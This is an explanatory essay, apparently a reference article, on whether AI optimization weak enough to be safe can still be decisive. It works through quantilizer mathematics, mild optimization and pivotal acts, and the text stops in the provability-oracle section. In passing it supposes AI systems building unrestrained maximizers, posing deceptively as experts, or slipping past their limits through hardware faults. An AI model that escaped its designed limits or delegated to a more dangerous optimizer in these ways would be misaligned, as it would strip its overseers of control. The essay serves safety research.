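# The argument that optimization weak enough to be safe is too weak to be transformative

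## What the argument says

Developers can try to make a powerful AI system safe by giving it goals that match what people want, or by limiting it so that its exact goals matter less. A limit might keep the system weak, confine its output to a narrow channel, make it stop once a task is done well enough, or keep its behaviour close to what a person would do in its place. The usual objection is that any limit tight enough to make a system safe also leaves it unable to do anything about the larger danger, which is that somebody else will build a powerful system without the limit.

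Most of the vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and from Arbital, a wiki he used in the mid-2010s to explain AI alignment. In *Safe but useless*, Yudkowsky (2016) gave a rock as the ideal model of a safe but useless agent and compared a restricted AI to safety scissors. Scissors just sharp enough to cut paper can still cause injury if someone tries hard enough. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber makes them harmless but also unable to cut paper. The wrapped scissors might still cut clay, but Yudkowsky wrote that this is no defence until someone names something very useful that people can do by cutting clay.

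Arbital's companion page *Relevant powerful agent* describes a bind in which proposals that severely restrict an AI tend to leave it with nothing to do that would resolve the larger dilemma, while proposals for AIs with enough impact run into all the usual difficulties of making advanced AI safe. Another companion page, *Relevant limited AI*, presents the way out as an open problem, which is to describe an AI whose limits make it much safer but still let it do something useful enough to prevent catastrophe. In 2022 Yudkowsky gave a flatly pessimistic answer in a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities about as broad as a human's) to kill everyone. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of the list, repeats that answer almost word for word.

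Yudkowsky argues in prose, without numbered premises, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. Avoiding catastrophe requires some task that changes the strategic situation, meaning who can build dangerous AI, how soon, and what anyone can do to prevent or survive it.
2. Every task of that kind takes more optimization than some threshold, P.
3. A limited optimizer is safe only while it optimizes less than some other threshold, S.
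4. P is greater than S.

If all four hold, a system that owes its safety to its limits cannot do the task that would make the world safe.

Without premise 1, weakness would not be a problem, since people could settle for weak systems. MIRI replies that a sponge is also very safe, but building one does not stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. MIRI estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The conclusion still allows for a strong system that is safe for another reason, such as having the right goals. MIRI compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design properties are actively maintained.

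### Measuring optimization in bits

Thresholds need a unit, and Yudkowsky had proposed one years earlier in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure ranks all possible outcomes by the system's preferences. If p is the probability that an outcome ranked at least as high as the actual one would have occurred without the system, then the system's optimization power is log2(1/p) bits.

Suppose a city wants a plan to cut traffic deaths, and its ordinary planners would match a certain excellent plan once in 1,024 attempts. A system that reliably delivers a plan that good exerts 10 bits of optimization, because 2^10 is 1,024. A one-in-a-million plan takes 19.9 bits. Each further bit halves the share of plans that are good enough, so a system that draws candidate plans and keeps the best has to draw twice as many.

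The answer depends heavily on what "without the system" means. Yudkowsky's example is a play as good as Shakespeare's, which nobody would get from a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book. Any competent writer exerts an enormous number of bits relative to random letters, but an average writer exerts almost none relative to the range of things that human writers produce. People who study limited optimizers mostly use the second kind of baseline. They call it a base distribution, meaning the spread of actions or plans, usually human ones, that the system would draw from if it did no selecting of its own. P and S are defined only relative to a baseline, and it has to be the same one for both.

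The measure has other weaknesses. A later post, *How to measure optimisation power*, raises the question of what counts as a "random try". One early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that wealth and power also let people reach improbable goals, so a result can be many bits from the default without any deep search behind it. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the number for the vast majority of real problems. Premise 4 therefore compares two quantities that nobody can calculate, so the case for it has to rest on reasoning about particular tasks and on experiments with systems much smaller than the ones at issue.

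### Why a slightly wrong goal is dangerous

Premise 3 is based on the fact that people cannot write down everything they care about. Designers instead give a system a proxy objective, a measurable goal that only approximately matches what they want. The match may be excellent for ordinary plans. But a search for the highest score also favors plans that the proxy scores too highly, and a harder search finds more of them.

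Suppose one plan in a million in the base distribution exploits a mistake in the proxy, and so outscores every plan that doesn't, but does serious harm. A system that draws 1,000 plans and carries out the best-scoring one has about a 0.1 per cent chance of picking a harmful plan. With a million draws the chance is 63 per cent, and with ten million the system is almost certain to pick one. Its goal is the same in all three cases. In this example, S is somewhere below 20 bits, depending on how much risk people will accept.

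If a plan able to change the strategic situation turns up once in a billion draws, reaching it takes about 30 bits. A pool of a billion plans also contains about a thousand harmful ones, each with a better score. This is a small example of P exceeding S. If instead decisive plans are one in a thousand and harmful ones are one in a billion, the same limited optimizer can find a decisive plan at little risk. On this picture, the argument depends heavily on whether decisive plans are rarer in human behaviour than plans that exploit the proxy's mistakes catastrophically (a plan that exploits a mistake and only wastes money does not count).

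An obvious response is to build systems that optimize less strongly. Arbital's *Mild optimization* names the idea and gives the standard example, in which a mild optimizer asked to paint one car pink does so and stops, without pursuing tiny improvements in its score. Arbital recommends the property because strong optimization puts stress on every flaw in a system, including flaws in the other safety measures. For instance, an AI told to keep its side effects low might push them towards zero by bizarre means and break whatever measure of side effects its designers had chosen. A mild optimizer would settle for "pretty low" and leave the measure intact.

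Mildness is hard to specify. Suppose the AI scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It still has a reason to go to extremes, because a 0.9999 probability of success is better than 0.999, and converting more of the world into pink cars might raise the probability by that much. Suppose instead that it may carry out any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. That rule permits mild plans, but it also permits extreme plans with a 99.999999 per cent chance. It even permits the system to build a second AI that maximizes without restraint, which might be the easiest way to get the car painted. According to Arbital, the central problem is keeping a mild optimizer mild when it can modify itself or build other systems. If nobody solves this problem, S could be very low for any system clever enough to build another.

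### "Pivotal" and "transformative"

In this argument, "transformative" means capable of a pivotal act, whereas forecasters usually use the word for AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Arbital's 2015 page *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". By late 2021, researchers were using the phrase for good events that make it certain or far more likely that the arrival of advanced AI passes without catastrophe.

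By that standard, curing cancer is not pivotal because, in Arbital's words, it is "good for you, but it didn't resolve the alignment problem". Proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market fail for the same reason. Events that would qualify include preventing the creation of any hostile superintelligence and raising human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive now. A world government with a powerful regime for monitoring dangerous technologies and a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of 120 are borderline cases.

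An AI that doubled economic growth and ended several diseases could be entirely safe, and transformative in the ordinary sense, without counting against the argument. Economic success shows that limited systems can be valuable, which few people on either side deny. A pivotal act could also shrink the economy, as a lasting shutdown of every advanced computing cluster on Earth would.

Arbital calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, one that people should refuse to stretch. The worry is that when a project is shown to matter less than its backers thought, they will be tempted to argue that it is still relevant by some longer route. In Arbital's example, a funder offers grants for AI safety, and an applicant would like to write about self-driving lorries and unemployment. Unemployment could slow growth, slower growth could make countries more hostile, and hostile countries might find it harder to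 avoid an AI arms race. Each step is possible, but the paper would make only a small contribution to something that thousands of other things also affect. Arbital reserves the term for acts that produce something the world would otherwise lack altogether.

An analogy with a deck of cards illustrates the same point. The deck contains many ordinary cards and some aces, which stand for superintelligences, red for good outcomes and black for bad ones. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace appears, however many ordinary cards come up first. Chess programs, trading systems and voice assistants are ordinary cards. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red would be pivotal. A card that slowed the deal by 1 per cent would not be, and neither would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent, although Arbital calls the latter highly desirable.

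The strict definition helps guard against wishful grant applications, but its last exclusion is somewhat doubtful. Thirty separate contributions of one percentage point each would together raise the odds from 50 to 80 per cent, yet none would meet the definition. Because the definition excludes small contributions individually, it can't show that their combined effect is small.

The size of an act's consequences also doesn't determine how much optimization it takes. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a single switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting it correctly takes one bit of optimization. If such a switch existed, a very weak machine could perform a pivotal act. Premise 2 is the claim that the real world contains nothing like this switch, and its supporters have to defend it with facts about the world.

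### The weakness version and the anchoring version

People often run together two arguments that share the four premises but mean different things by a limited optimizer.

In the first version, the system lacks ability. It is passively safe, meaning that it could not do great harm whatever its goals were, just as a pocket calculator could not. The slogan of this weakness version, "There are no pivotal weak acts", comes from Yudkowsky's 2022 list (the MIRI edition has "uses" for "acts"). A pivotal weak act would have to meet three conditions: an AI could perform it while too weak to be dangerous, it would stop every other AI from destroying the world a year later, and people could not already do it without AI. MIRI thinks the third condition rules out the first. If people need an AI for the job, they are relying on it to do things they could not figure out how to do themselves, against opponents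 about as capable as they are, and a system that can do that is not weak.

This reasoning has a gap, because people fail to do things for many reasons besides not being able to figure them out, such as running out of time, money, patience or trust. A very large amount of ordinary, competent work might accomplish something that no existing team can, even if a good professional could do every step. The slogan leaves open whether a million copies of a middling worker still count as a weak system. MIRI has a better reply to the suggestion that an AI could be strong in one harmless specialty. The methods that solve hard problems tend to carry over to neighbouring ones, so nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

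The anchoring version concerns systems that may be very able but optimize mildly or stay near human behaviour. The standard example is a quantilizer, which ranks the plans in a base distribution by estimated value and picks at random from some top fraction, such as the best 1 per cent. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* states the problem most clearly, using a language model trained on human writing as the source of the plans. A system that draws one plan from this source behaves like a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve open problems in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the base distribution.

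Drawing more plans, or asking for the plans of an unusually capable person, improves the results but moves them further from anything people have reason to trust. The model might produce the work of a biologist more brilliant than any who is likely to exist, or the work of a deceptive AI posing as one. Arbital's page on mild optimization makes the same point about quantilizers, noting that their policies would seem to fall short of good long-run outcomes if such outcomes are very improbable given the status quo.

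The versions attribute safety to different properties, so evidence can refute one without refuting the other. A narrow tool of modest ability that proved decisive would refute the weakness version. A very capable model that did decisive work while staying close to human behaviour would refute the anchoring version but not the slogan about weak acts, since that model would not be weak. It also matters whether each action or the total result has to stay close to human behaviour. Emulated human researchers running at many times normal speed would take only actions that a person would take, but Arbital counts creating them as a potential pivotal act.

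### What would refute each premise

Premise 1 fails if the risk can be reduced without any single decisive task. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the necessary improvements could come from many undramatic actions by many people and AI systems, which he calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". He also remarks that talk of pivotal acts tends to assume that doom is the default. A defender of the argument can drop the single task and claim instead that the contributions taken together still need more optimization than limited systems can safely supply. This claim is weaker and harder to support by pointing to any particular task.

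Refuting premise 2 would take only one example of a task that meets the guarded definition, with an account of how a system below some modest level of optimization could carry it out. Proving the premise is much harder, since it covers every possible task, including those nobody has thought of. MIRI observes that nobody has found a pivotal weak act "and not for want of people looking for them". That is some evidence for the premise, though it is stronger for simple acts, which a few people can think of in an afternoon, than for complicated ones. Arbital's usual example of a safe but useless machine is one that only certifies mathematical theorems as provable, but Arbital grants that a sufficiently clever use for the machine would make MIRI reclassify it as a high priority.

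To refute premise 3, a critic would need an example of a limited optimizer that stays safe well past the point where the argument implies it would become unsafe. This could happen if harmful plans are much rarer in human behaviour than the argument assumes, or if people or simple software can confirm that the system's output is correct and safe without trusting the system. The premise could also be wrong because a limited optimizer might be unsafe at any strength, since a base distribution drawn from human behaviour includes the behaviour of some people with terrible intentions. That would refute premise 3 as written but make the argument's conclusion more pessimistic.

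Arbital's open problem is in effect a request for counterexamples to premises 2 and 4, and Arbital lists three kinds. In the first, the task's goal would be so easy to specify that the proxy has hardly any mistakes to exploit. In the second, a known algorithm that does not improve itself could do the task, which would remove the worry that a mild system turns itself into something else. In the third, the AI would have so few options that people can foresee all of them, but one would be a trustworthy solution that nobody could have found otherwise. The first two kinds would raise S, and the third would show that a very small search can produce a useful answer.

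Premise 4 could be false even if the other three are true. Carlsmith describes a possible "sweet spot", a range in which AI systems are capable enough to improve humanity's position radically but still have no way to disempower humanity. The view that no such range exists, which he calls the "no sweet spot view", is roughly premise 4 in terms of capability. His bar for usefulness is lower than Arbital's, since radical improvement need not come from one act. He also thinks people can change S. Better computer security and closer monitoring close off ways for an AI to do harm, so they may make a system passively safe that would otherwise be dangerous. P can change too, for instance if governments become more willing to act on a modest AI's output. A gap between P and S might still be of no use. Carlsmith worries that developers could pass through the sweet spot too quickly to benefit from it,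 or could fail to get useful work out of suitable systems.

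## What mathematics proves about limited optimizers

Nobody can calculate P or S for a real task, but people can prove how the two are related for some limited optimizers. Most of the proofs concern quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 while she was a research fellow at MIRI. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's summary of her work, describes the design as a compromise between a human and a system that maximizes expected utility. The utility estimate helps the system find new ways to reach good outcomes, while the human base distribution keeps its strategies safer and more predictable.

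Taylor's theorems limit how dangerous a quantilizer can be at a given strength. They support one part of the argument, because this limit loosens in proportion to the quantilizer's strength. But they don't establish premise 4, and for some tasks they count against it.

### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer ranks plans by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of its base distribution. To find that fraction, it starts with the highest-ranked plan and works down, adding up the plans' base probabilities until the total reaches q. If the last plan would take the total past q, the quantilizer counts only as much of that plan's probability as is needed to reach q. It then picks one of these plans at random, in proportion to the probabilities it counted.

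Suppose a city's planners would propose one of four traffic schemes, with probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent, and the rarer schemes are better. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the best 10 per cent of this distribution, which is made up of the best scheme's 5 points and 5 of the next best scheme's 15. It therefore picks each of these two schemes half the time and never picks the others. With q = 1, it would behave like the planners. With q at 0.05 or below, it would always pick the best scheme the planners might propose.

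The best scheme has become ten times as likely, and with q = 0.1 no scheme's probability can rise by more than that. In general, a plan with probability p(a) under the base distribution has probability of at most p(a)/q under the quantilizer, because the quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the total probability and scales it up by 1/q. Now suppose that each plan has a hidden cost c(a), which may be zero but never negative. Adding up over all plans gives

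expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ sum of (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

Choosing from the top 10 per cent of plans does at most ten times as much harm on average as ordinary behaviour, and choosing from the top 1 per cent does at most a hundred times as much. This limit holds even if designers don't know which plans are harmful.

A plan from the top fraction q takes at least log2(1/q) bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure. Each additional bit halves q and doubles the upper bound on expected cost.

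The simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw n plans and keep the best. A similar limit applies, because the system can only pick a plan it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given plan at least once is at most n times p(a). In the earlier example, a thousand draws therefore gave about a 0.1 per cent chance of picking a one-in-a-million harmful plan. But the method takes a lot of computation. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* observes that log2(1/q) bits of optimization take about 1/q draws, so a developer who wants a more capable system may do better to train a bigger model for longer. At q = 10^-9, the system would have to write and assess about a billion plans to make one choice. *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appeared, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

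### The best guarantee against an adversary

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any rule that keeps expected cost to at most 1/q times the base distribution's, no matter which actions are costly.

In the proof, if a rule gives some plan a probability above p(a)/q, an adversary can put all the cost on that plan and make the rule break the limit. A rule that keeps to the limit therefore can't give any plan a probability above p(a)/q. The rule that gets the most utility under these caps is a quantilizer, which gives the best plan its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

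The adversary in this proof knows the rule in advance and can distribute harm across plans in the most damaging way, provided that ordinary behaviour causes no more harm than expected on average. Nobody arranges a real proxy's mistakes this way. If a plan's harm were unrelated to its proxy score, a much stronger optimizer would cause no extra harm. But overrated plans tend to gather near the top of any ranking, so the adversary isn't wildly exaggerated.

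The same reasoning reveals a weakness in systems that use a penalty instead of a cap. Such a system might subtract points for unusual behaviour and then carry out the plan with the highest total. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that its expected losses can be unlimited. If the chosen plan had a base probability of one in a billion, the system has made it a billion times as likely. When plans can vary continuously, each exact plan has a base probability of zero, so no multiple of the base distribution's expected loss limits the harm. Increasing the penalty does not restore the guarantee if the system still always settles on one plan.

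Optimality also distinguishes a method less than it seems to. A reader commenting on Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) noted that almost any sensible way of restraining an optimizer is optimal against some adversary. This includes the penalty on average divergence from a reference model that developers often use when training language models. It would be more useful to know which imaginary adversary most resembles the mistakes in real proxies, but Taylor's theorem can't establish that.

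### When the guarantee covers a decisive task

Let s be the chance that a plan from the base distribution achieves the task, and let h be the chance that it causes a catastrophe. Suppose that the quantilizer ranks successful plans above all others and that q equals s. It then picks at random from the successful plans, and its risk is the share of those plans that are catastrophic:

P(catastrophe given success) = P(catastrophe and success) / s ≤ h/s.

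The inequality holds because plans that do both can't be more common than catastrophic plans in general.

Suppose one human plan in a billion is catastrophic, so h = 10^-9. If one plan in a million achieves the task, s is 10^-6, and the quantilizer needs about 20 bits of optimization. Its risk of catastrophe is then at most h/s, or 0.1 per cent. If s is 10^-12, the quantilizer needs about 40 bits, and h/s is 1,000, which guarantees nothing because no probability is greater than 1.

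More generally, if people will accept a risk of r, the guarantee covers every task for which s is at least h/r. In the terms of the argument, P is log2(1/s) and S is at least log2(r/h). With h = 10^-9 and an acceptable risk of 1 per cent, S is at least 23 bits. This holds even if the proxy is badly wrong, because a bad ranking can make the quantilizer fail at its task but can't push the risk above h/q.

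To state the condition in terms of benefit and harm, suppose success has value V and a catastrophe does harm L. The quantilizer is then sure to do more good than harm on average if V is greater than (h/s)L, or equivalently if sV is greater than hL. Here sV and hL are the expected benefit and expected harm when ordinary people attempt the task. Quantilizing multiplies the benefit by 1/s and may multiply the harm by as much, so the guarantee justifies running a quantilizer only if people who tried the same task would already do more good than harm on average.

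#### What a lapsed guarantee means

When h/s is above 1, the risk could still be tiny. If success and catastrophe are unrelated, the risk stays at one in a billion however rare success is. For a task with s = 10^-12 to carry a 10 per cent risk, successful plans would have to be a hundred million times as likely to be catastrophic as ordinary ones. The argument therefore also needs the claim that plans able to change the strategic situation are unusually harmful by nature. The earlier example of a billion plans made a similar assumption, that harmful plans would outscore the decisive one on the proxy. Taylor's mathematics does not imply this.

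The guarantee depends on h, which nobody knows. To be 95 per cent confident from trials alone that h is below one in a billion, people would have to carry out about three billion plans without a catastrophe. Confidence that h is this low therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as the fact that very few individuals have the means to cause a global disaster. But that evidence is about plans that people carry out themselves, and the same plan might be more dangerous if an AI system carried it out faster or with better access to computers.

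If s is zero, no setting of q helps, because a quantilizer never picks a plan that has zero probability under the base distribution. A trained model of human behaviour might still give such a plan a tiny probability. But that probability would come from the model's errors, and the safety of ordinary human plans would be no reason to trust this plan.

Designers can change s by changing the baseline. If a robot has to make coffee, random signals to its motors would almost never work, so a quantilizer that starts from them needs an extremely small q. If the baseline is people steering the robot with a joystick, and they succeed half the time, q = 1/2 is enough, which is one bit of optimization. For a decisive task, the equivalent would be to draw plans from expert teams with good tools instead of from average people. That improves the guarantee as long as h doesn't rise as fast as s.

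Taylor also suggested targeted-impact quantilization, another way to get more from the same limit. Designers require the system to have little impact only within a restricted domain, rather than overall. MIRI says this may bring a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximizing without proportional harm. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn wrote that he could not see where the improvement comes from, since the final condition looked to him exactly like an ordinary quantilizer's, but that he was probably missing something.

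### Tasks with many steps

So far we have treated a plan as a single choice, but a decisive task would probably involve a long series of choices. A quantilizer could choose the whole series at once, which keeps the limit at 1/q, or it could choose each step separately from the top fraction q of human actions at that point. Choosing each step separately is much more practical because the system needn't foresee everything at the start, but it can make the guarantee much weaker.

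A two-round game illustrates the difference. In each round the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that many points, and the base distribution treats all numbers as equally likely. A 0.125-quantilizer that chooses both numbers together picks from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. These are an eighth of all pairs, so the expected harm is at most 8 times that of the base distribution. If it quantilizes each round separately, both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1. Only a 64th of all pairs lie in that corner, so if all the hidden harm is there, the expected harm is 64 times that of the base distribution.

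With n separate steps, the factor can reach (1/q)^n. For 20 steps with q = 0.1, it is 10^20, or about 66 bits. Each step is only modestly better than an ordinary one, but people would almost never produce the whole series.

If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each step, a q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the ordinary amount, both at each step and over the whole series. Suppose each of 20 ordinary steps has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe on its own. The total risk is about 2 in 100 million for ordinary behaviour and at most about 2 in 10 million for a 0.1-quantilizer. If the catastrophe can instead depend on the combination of all 20 steps, the limit is 10^20 times the ordinary risk, which is too high to be useful.

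Suppose a task succeeds only when all 20 steps are in the top tenth of human performance, so an ordinary series of steps succeeds once in 10^20 attempts. The guarantee easily covers this task when it is treated as 20 choices with separate harms, even though the same task treated as one choice would be far beyond any guarantee that a plausible value of h could support. A long project can therefore put P at 66 bits and still be safe, because the limit applies to each step rather than to the total.

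But the assumption of separate harms can fail in ways that are hard to notice. Taylor gives the example of a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute, where the base distribution makes both equally likely. Unknown to the designers, another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes runs the record as a program. A particular series of trades would spell out the code of a hostile AI. No trade in that series is more than twice as likely as usual, so anyone who added up the harm from each trade would conclude that the trader could be at most twice as harmful as random trading. Taylor does not think that quantilizing each trade would really produce this series, only that the assumption of separate harms can hide an enormous danger.

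Steps can also interact in more mundane ways. A good decision at step five might put the system in a position that people seldom reach, where ordinary actions are much riskier than usual. In that case, limiting each action relative to what a person would do there is not enough to keep the system safe.

In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy worked out a version of quantilization that deals with this problem. She uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system moves among a finite set of states, its actions influence which state comes next, and each state has a known reward. Kosoy adds unknown penalties to the states. The designers know only that a reference policy, such as a person's usual way of acting, incurs a limited penalty on average. Kosoy compares the share of time the system spends in each state with the share under the reference policy, giving less weight to the distant future.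 If no state's share is more than ten times its share under the reference policy, the system's average penalty can't be more than ten times the reference policy's.

Her "quantilal" policy maximizes expected reward minus η times the largest of these ratios, where η sets how much unusual behaviour counts against a policy. The ratio covers the whole course of the task, so it doesn't automatically grow with every step. In *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018), Kosoy found the policy with linear programming, a routine method for optimizing under constraints. This takes time polynomial in the size of the model, as ordinary planning does. With a suitable discount on future rewards, the system can also choose its actions from its present state alone.

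Her proofs require a complete model of the environment and penalties that belong to individual states. Designers could cover the trading program by defining each state to include the entire history, but then the ratios can grow exponentially again. A reader of Gillen raised much the same worry, noting that a policy can be unlikely overall even if each of its actions is likely, and suggesting that tasks seldom divide into separate parts. Whether this worry applies probably varies by task. An engineer can check a faulty bridge design because the harm comes from that one design, whereas the harm from gradually building influence over an organization comes from the pattern of actions.

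### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short message?

A contributor to LessWrong argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer whose plan must fit into log2(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. The contributor called quantilizers a failure because MIRI had already considered controlling AI systems by restricting their inputs and outputs and found the idea unsatisfactory.

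A perfect optimizer limited to strategies with short descriptions can match a quantilizer. Suppose a list contains random strategies in a fixed order. About one in every 1/q of them is in the top fraction q, so the optimizer can find one fairly early in the list and give its position in about log2(1/q) bits. With a few more bits to describe the list, it does at least as well as the quantilizer. A quantilizer can also match the optimizer. Suppose the best strategy that fits into n bits does very well. If a strategy's probability halves with each extra bit of its description, this strategy turns up about once in 2^n random draws, so a quantilizer with q a little below 2^-n must do at least as well.

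The result depends on a base distribution of random strategies, in which strategies with short descriptions are common and sensible strategies are not. Taylor's proposal instead uses human behaviour as the base distribution. The corresponding optimizer would be an imitation of a person, with a perfect optimizer choosing the random numbers that determine what the person does. For a 0.25-quantilizer, the perfect optimizer would choose two bits, which select one of four possible behaviours. This is far less alarming than a machine that composes its own plans from nothing.

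The size of the constant also matters. A 0.1-quantilizer has only 3.3 bits, and describing a list of strategies could easily take more bits than that. If so, the equivalence has almost no bearing on the quantilizers that people might actually use. Equal performance also doesn't imply equal safety, because two systems can score equally well on every task even if only one contains a powerful search process that might find a way around its limits, for instance by exploiting a hardware fault.

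The comparison still gives a sense of scale. Forty bits are enough to write five characters of ordinary computer text, or to pick one item from a list of about a trillion. Hardly any item would be useful if the list held random strings, but one picked from a trillion serious human plans might be excellent. Whether it could be decisive depends on what people are able to write down, which is the same uncertainty about s as before.

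### When costs can be negative

Taylor's guarantee requires hidden costs to be zero or more. Real plans also have hidden benefits, and Carey analyzes that case. He splits true performance into the explicit reward, which is the proxy score, and an implicit reward that covers everything the proxy leaves out. He assumes that human demonstrations are adequate, meaning that their average implicit reward is at least −k, where k is small. The best available guarantee depends on how good or bad the implicit reward can be.

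| Limits on the implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's expected proxy score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c, no upper limit | Imitation or full optimization, whichever guarantees more | Demonstrators' average score − k, or the highest score − c |
| No limit either way | Imitation | Demonstrators' average score − k |

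If harm is limited but benefits are not, a partial optimizer is a poor compromise. Once a system departs from human behaviour, the worst-case harm may already be at its limit, c. In that case, optimizing for the highest possible score increases the benefit without increasing the worst-case harm.

If hidden losses and benefits have no limit, any departure from imitation can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose people choose equally often between two actions, and a 0.5-quantilizer always takes the one with the higher score. That action might have a hidden loss of a million while the other has a hidden benefit of a million. The human average is zero, so the demonstrations look adequate, but the quantilizer loses a million every time. The same example works with any number in place of a million.

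The first row of the table is less reassuring than it looks for a decisive task, where outcomes could be hugely good or hugely bad. If hidden benefits can be as large as hidden harms, and q is one half or less, the guaranteed upper bound on the loss is at least c. The loss can't exceed c even without the theorem, so Carey's guarantee on overall performance adds nothing for such a task if the quantilizer is stronger than about one bit.

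The limit of h/s still holds, because the probability of a catastrophe can't be negative and no hidden benefit cancels it out. But h is harder to estimate. Human plans may turn out well on average without catastrophes being rare among them, since large benefits may be offsetting large harms. Taylor raised the related problem that ordinary actions might have very good or very bad distant consequences that roughly balance, and a quantilizer could preserve the bad ones without the good.

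Carey thinks the case without limits is the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, which would leave imitation as the only strategy with a guarantee. Imitation might still achieve a lot, since imitated people could work much faster than real ones, but they wouldn't think any better. He regards the question as open for narrower tasks. In his small simulated tasks, quantilizers did better than full optimizers even where no theorem favoured them.

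#### Choosing q

Designers still have to choose q, which sets how strongly the quantilizer optimizes. Gillen objects that they don't know the hidden cost function or how much cost is too much, so they can't sensibly derive q from a limit on cost. He suggests deriving it from the proxy's reliability, which they can estimate by testing the proxy on examples left out of its training.

Suppose that plans have proxy scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy never underrates a plan but overrates plans by k on average. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top fraction q of plans has an expected score of 1 − q/2 and an expected overrating of at most k/q, so its expected true value is at least 1 − q/2 − k/q. This lower bound is highest when q is the square root of 2k. With k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1 and the bound is 0.9, compared with an expected true value of 0.495 for plain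 imitation. If the proxy becomes a hundred times as accurate, the best q falls to 0.01, which adds only 3.3 bits of optimization.

By this rule, 30 bits of selection would need a proxy with an average error of about 5 × 10^-19. The example somewhat understates the value of strong optimization, because evenly spread scores leave little to gain near the top. When a few plans are enormously better than the rest, a smaller q is worth more risk. But the required accuracy still rises quickly whenever the limit k/q matters.

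Reliability estimates may also be much too cautious. Gillen cites a theoretical upper limit of about 16 per cent on the error rate of a program that reads handwritten digits, whose true error rate was an estimated 1.8 per cent. In the example above, an overestimate of that size would mean about 1.6 fewer bits of optimization. Gillen also finds that a quantilizer isn't always the best rule once designers know more about the proxy's uncertainty. The best rule sometimes leaves out the highest-scoring plans as well as the low-scoring ones.

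One reader warned that with every scheme of this kind, people will always be tempted to let the system optimize slightly more, since each small step does little damage, and they may discover the threshold only after crossing it. Gillen replied that a calculated q should be a little harder to tamper with than one picked by hand.

### Satisficing and aiming at a target

An older idea for mild optimization is satisficing, in which a system accepts any plan that reaches a minimum expected utility. The 95 per cent rule for painting a car was an example, and it failed because it also allowed the system to follow extreme plans or build a maximizer. A satisficer has no cap like p(a)/q to make such plans unlikely.

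MIRI argues that quantilizers can avoid delegating decisions to a maximizer. If people would very rarely delegate this way, a quantilizer will rarely do so either, even when delegation has the highest expected utility. Suppose one human plan in a million involves such delegation. A 0.01-quantilizer then picks such a plan with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. At q = 10^-6, the bound gives no protection, so a quantilizer strong enough to achieve something very rare may also be strong enough to delegate its work to a more dangerous system. The base rate also isn't obviously tiny, since some people build optimizers professionally.

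The SatisfIA research project takes a different approach, which *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction* (2024) describes. Its agents' goals are constraints, or "aspirations", and the agents maximize nothing. For example, an agent might have to bring a patient's body mass or the average global temperature to a certain value. *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024) defines the goal as a particular total for some measured quantity over the whole task, where a higher total isn't better. The project also sketches how to handle several quantities at once. In *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, for example, a shopper cares about both how many apples to buy and the most money to spend.

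A fixed target removes one reason for going to extremes. Unlike the maximizer in the pink car example, an agent that aims for an expected result of exactly 0.95 gains nothing by pushing its chance of success higher. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* reports promising preliminary results for a version of this idea that learns by trial and error. The results come from bandit problems, which are among the simplest in the field and require an agent to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs.

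The target alone doesn't ensure mild behaviour, because many plans can hit it. An agent could reach an expected result of 0.95 by following an extreme plan that is nearly certain to succeed 95 per cent of the time and doing nothing otherwise. It needs another rule for choosing among the plans that meet the target, and its safety depends heavily on that rule. A fixed target also doesn't make a decisive task easier. If human plans reach the target once in 10^12 attempts, hitting it takes about 40 bits of optimization, even for an agent that doesn't try to exceed it.

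## The case that decisive tasks need strong optimization

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI think through particular tasks to argue about how rare decisive plans are and how many of them would also be catastrophic, which theorems about quantilizers can't establish. They start with a system that seems safe and ask what anyone could do with it, or start with an act that would clearly be decisive and ask what it would require.

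### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky's cleanest example of a safe system is a provability oracle. It is a superintelligence in a sealed box that can tell the outside world only whether a given theorem is provable from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics.

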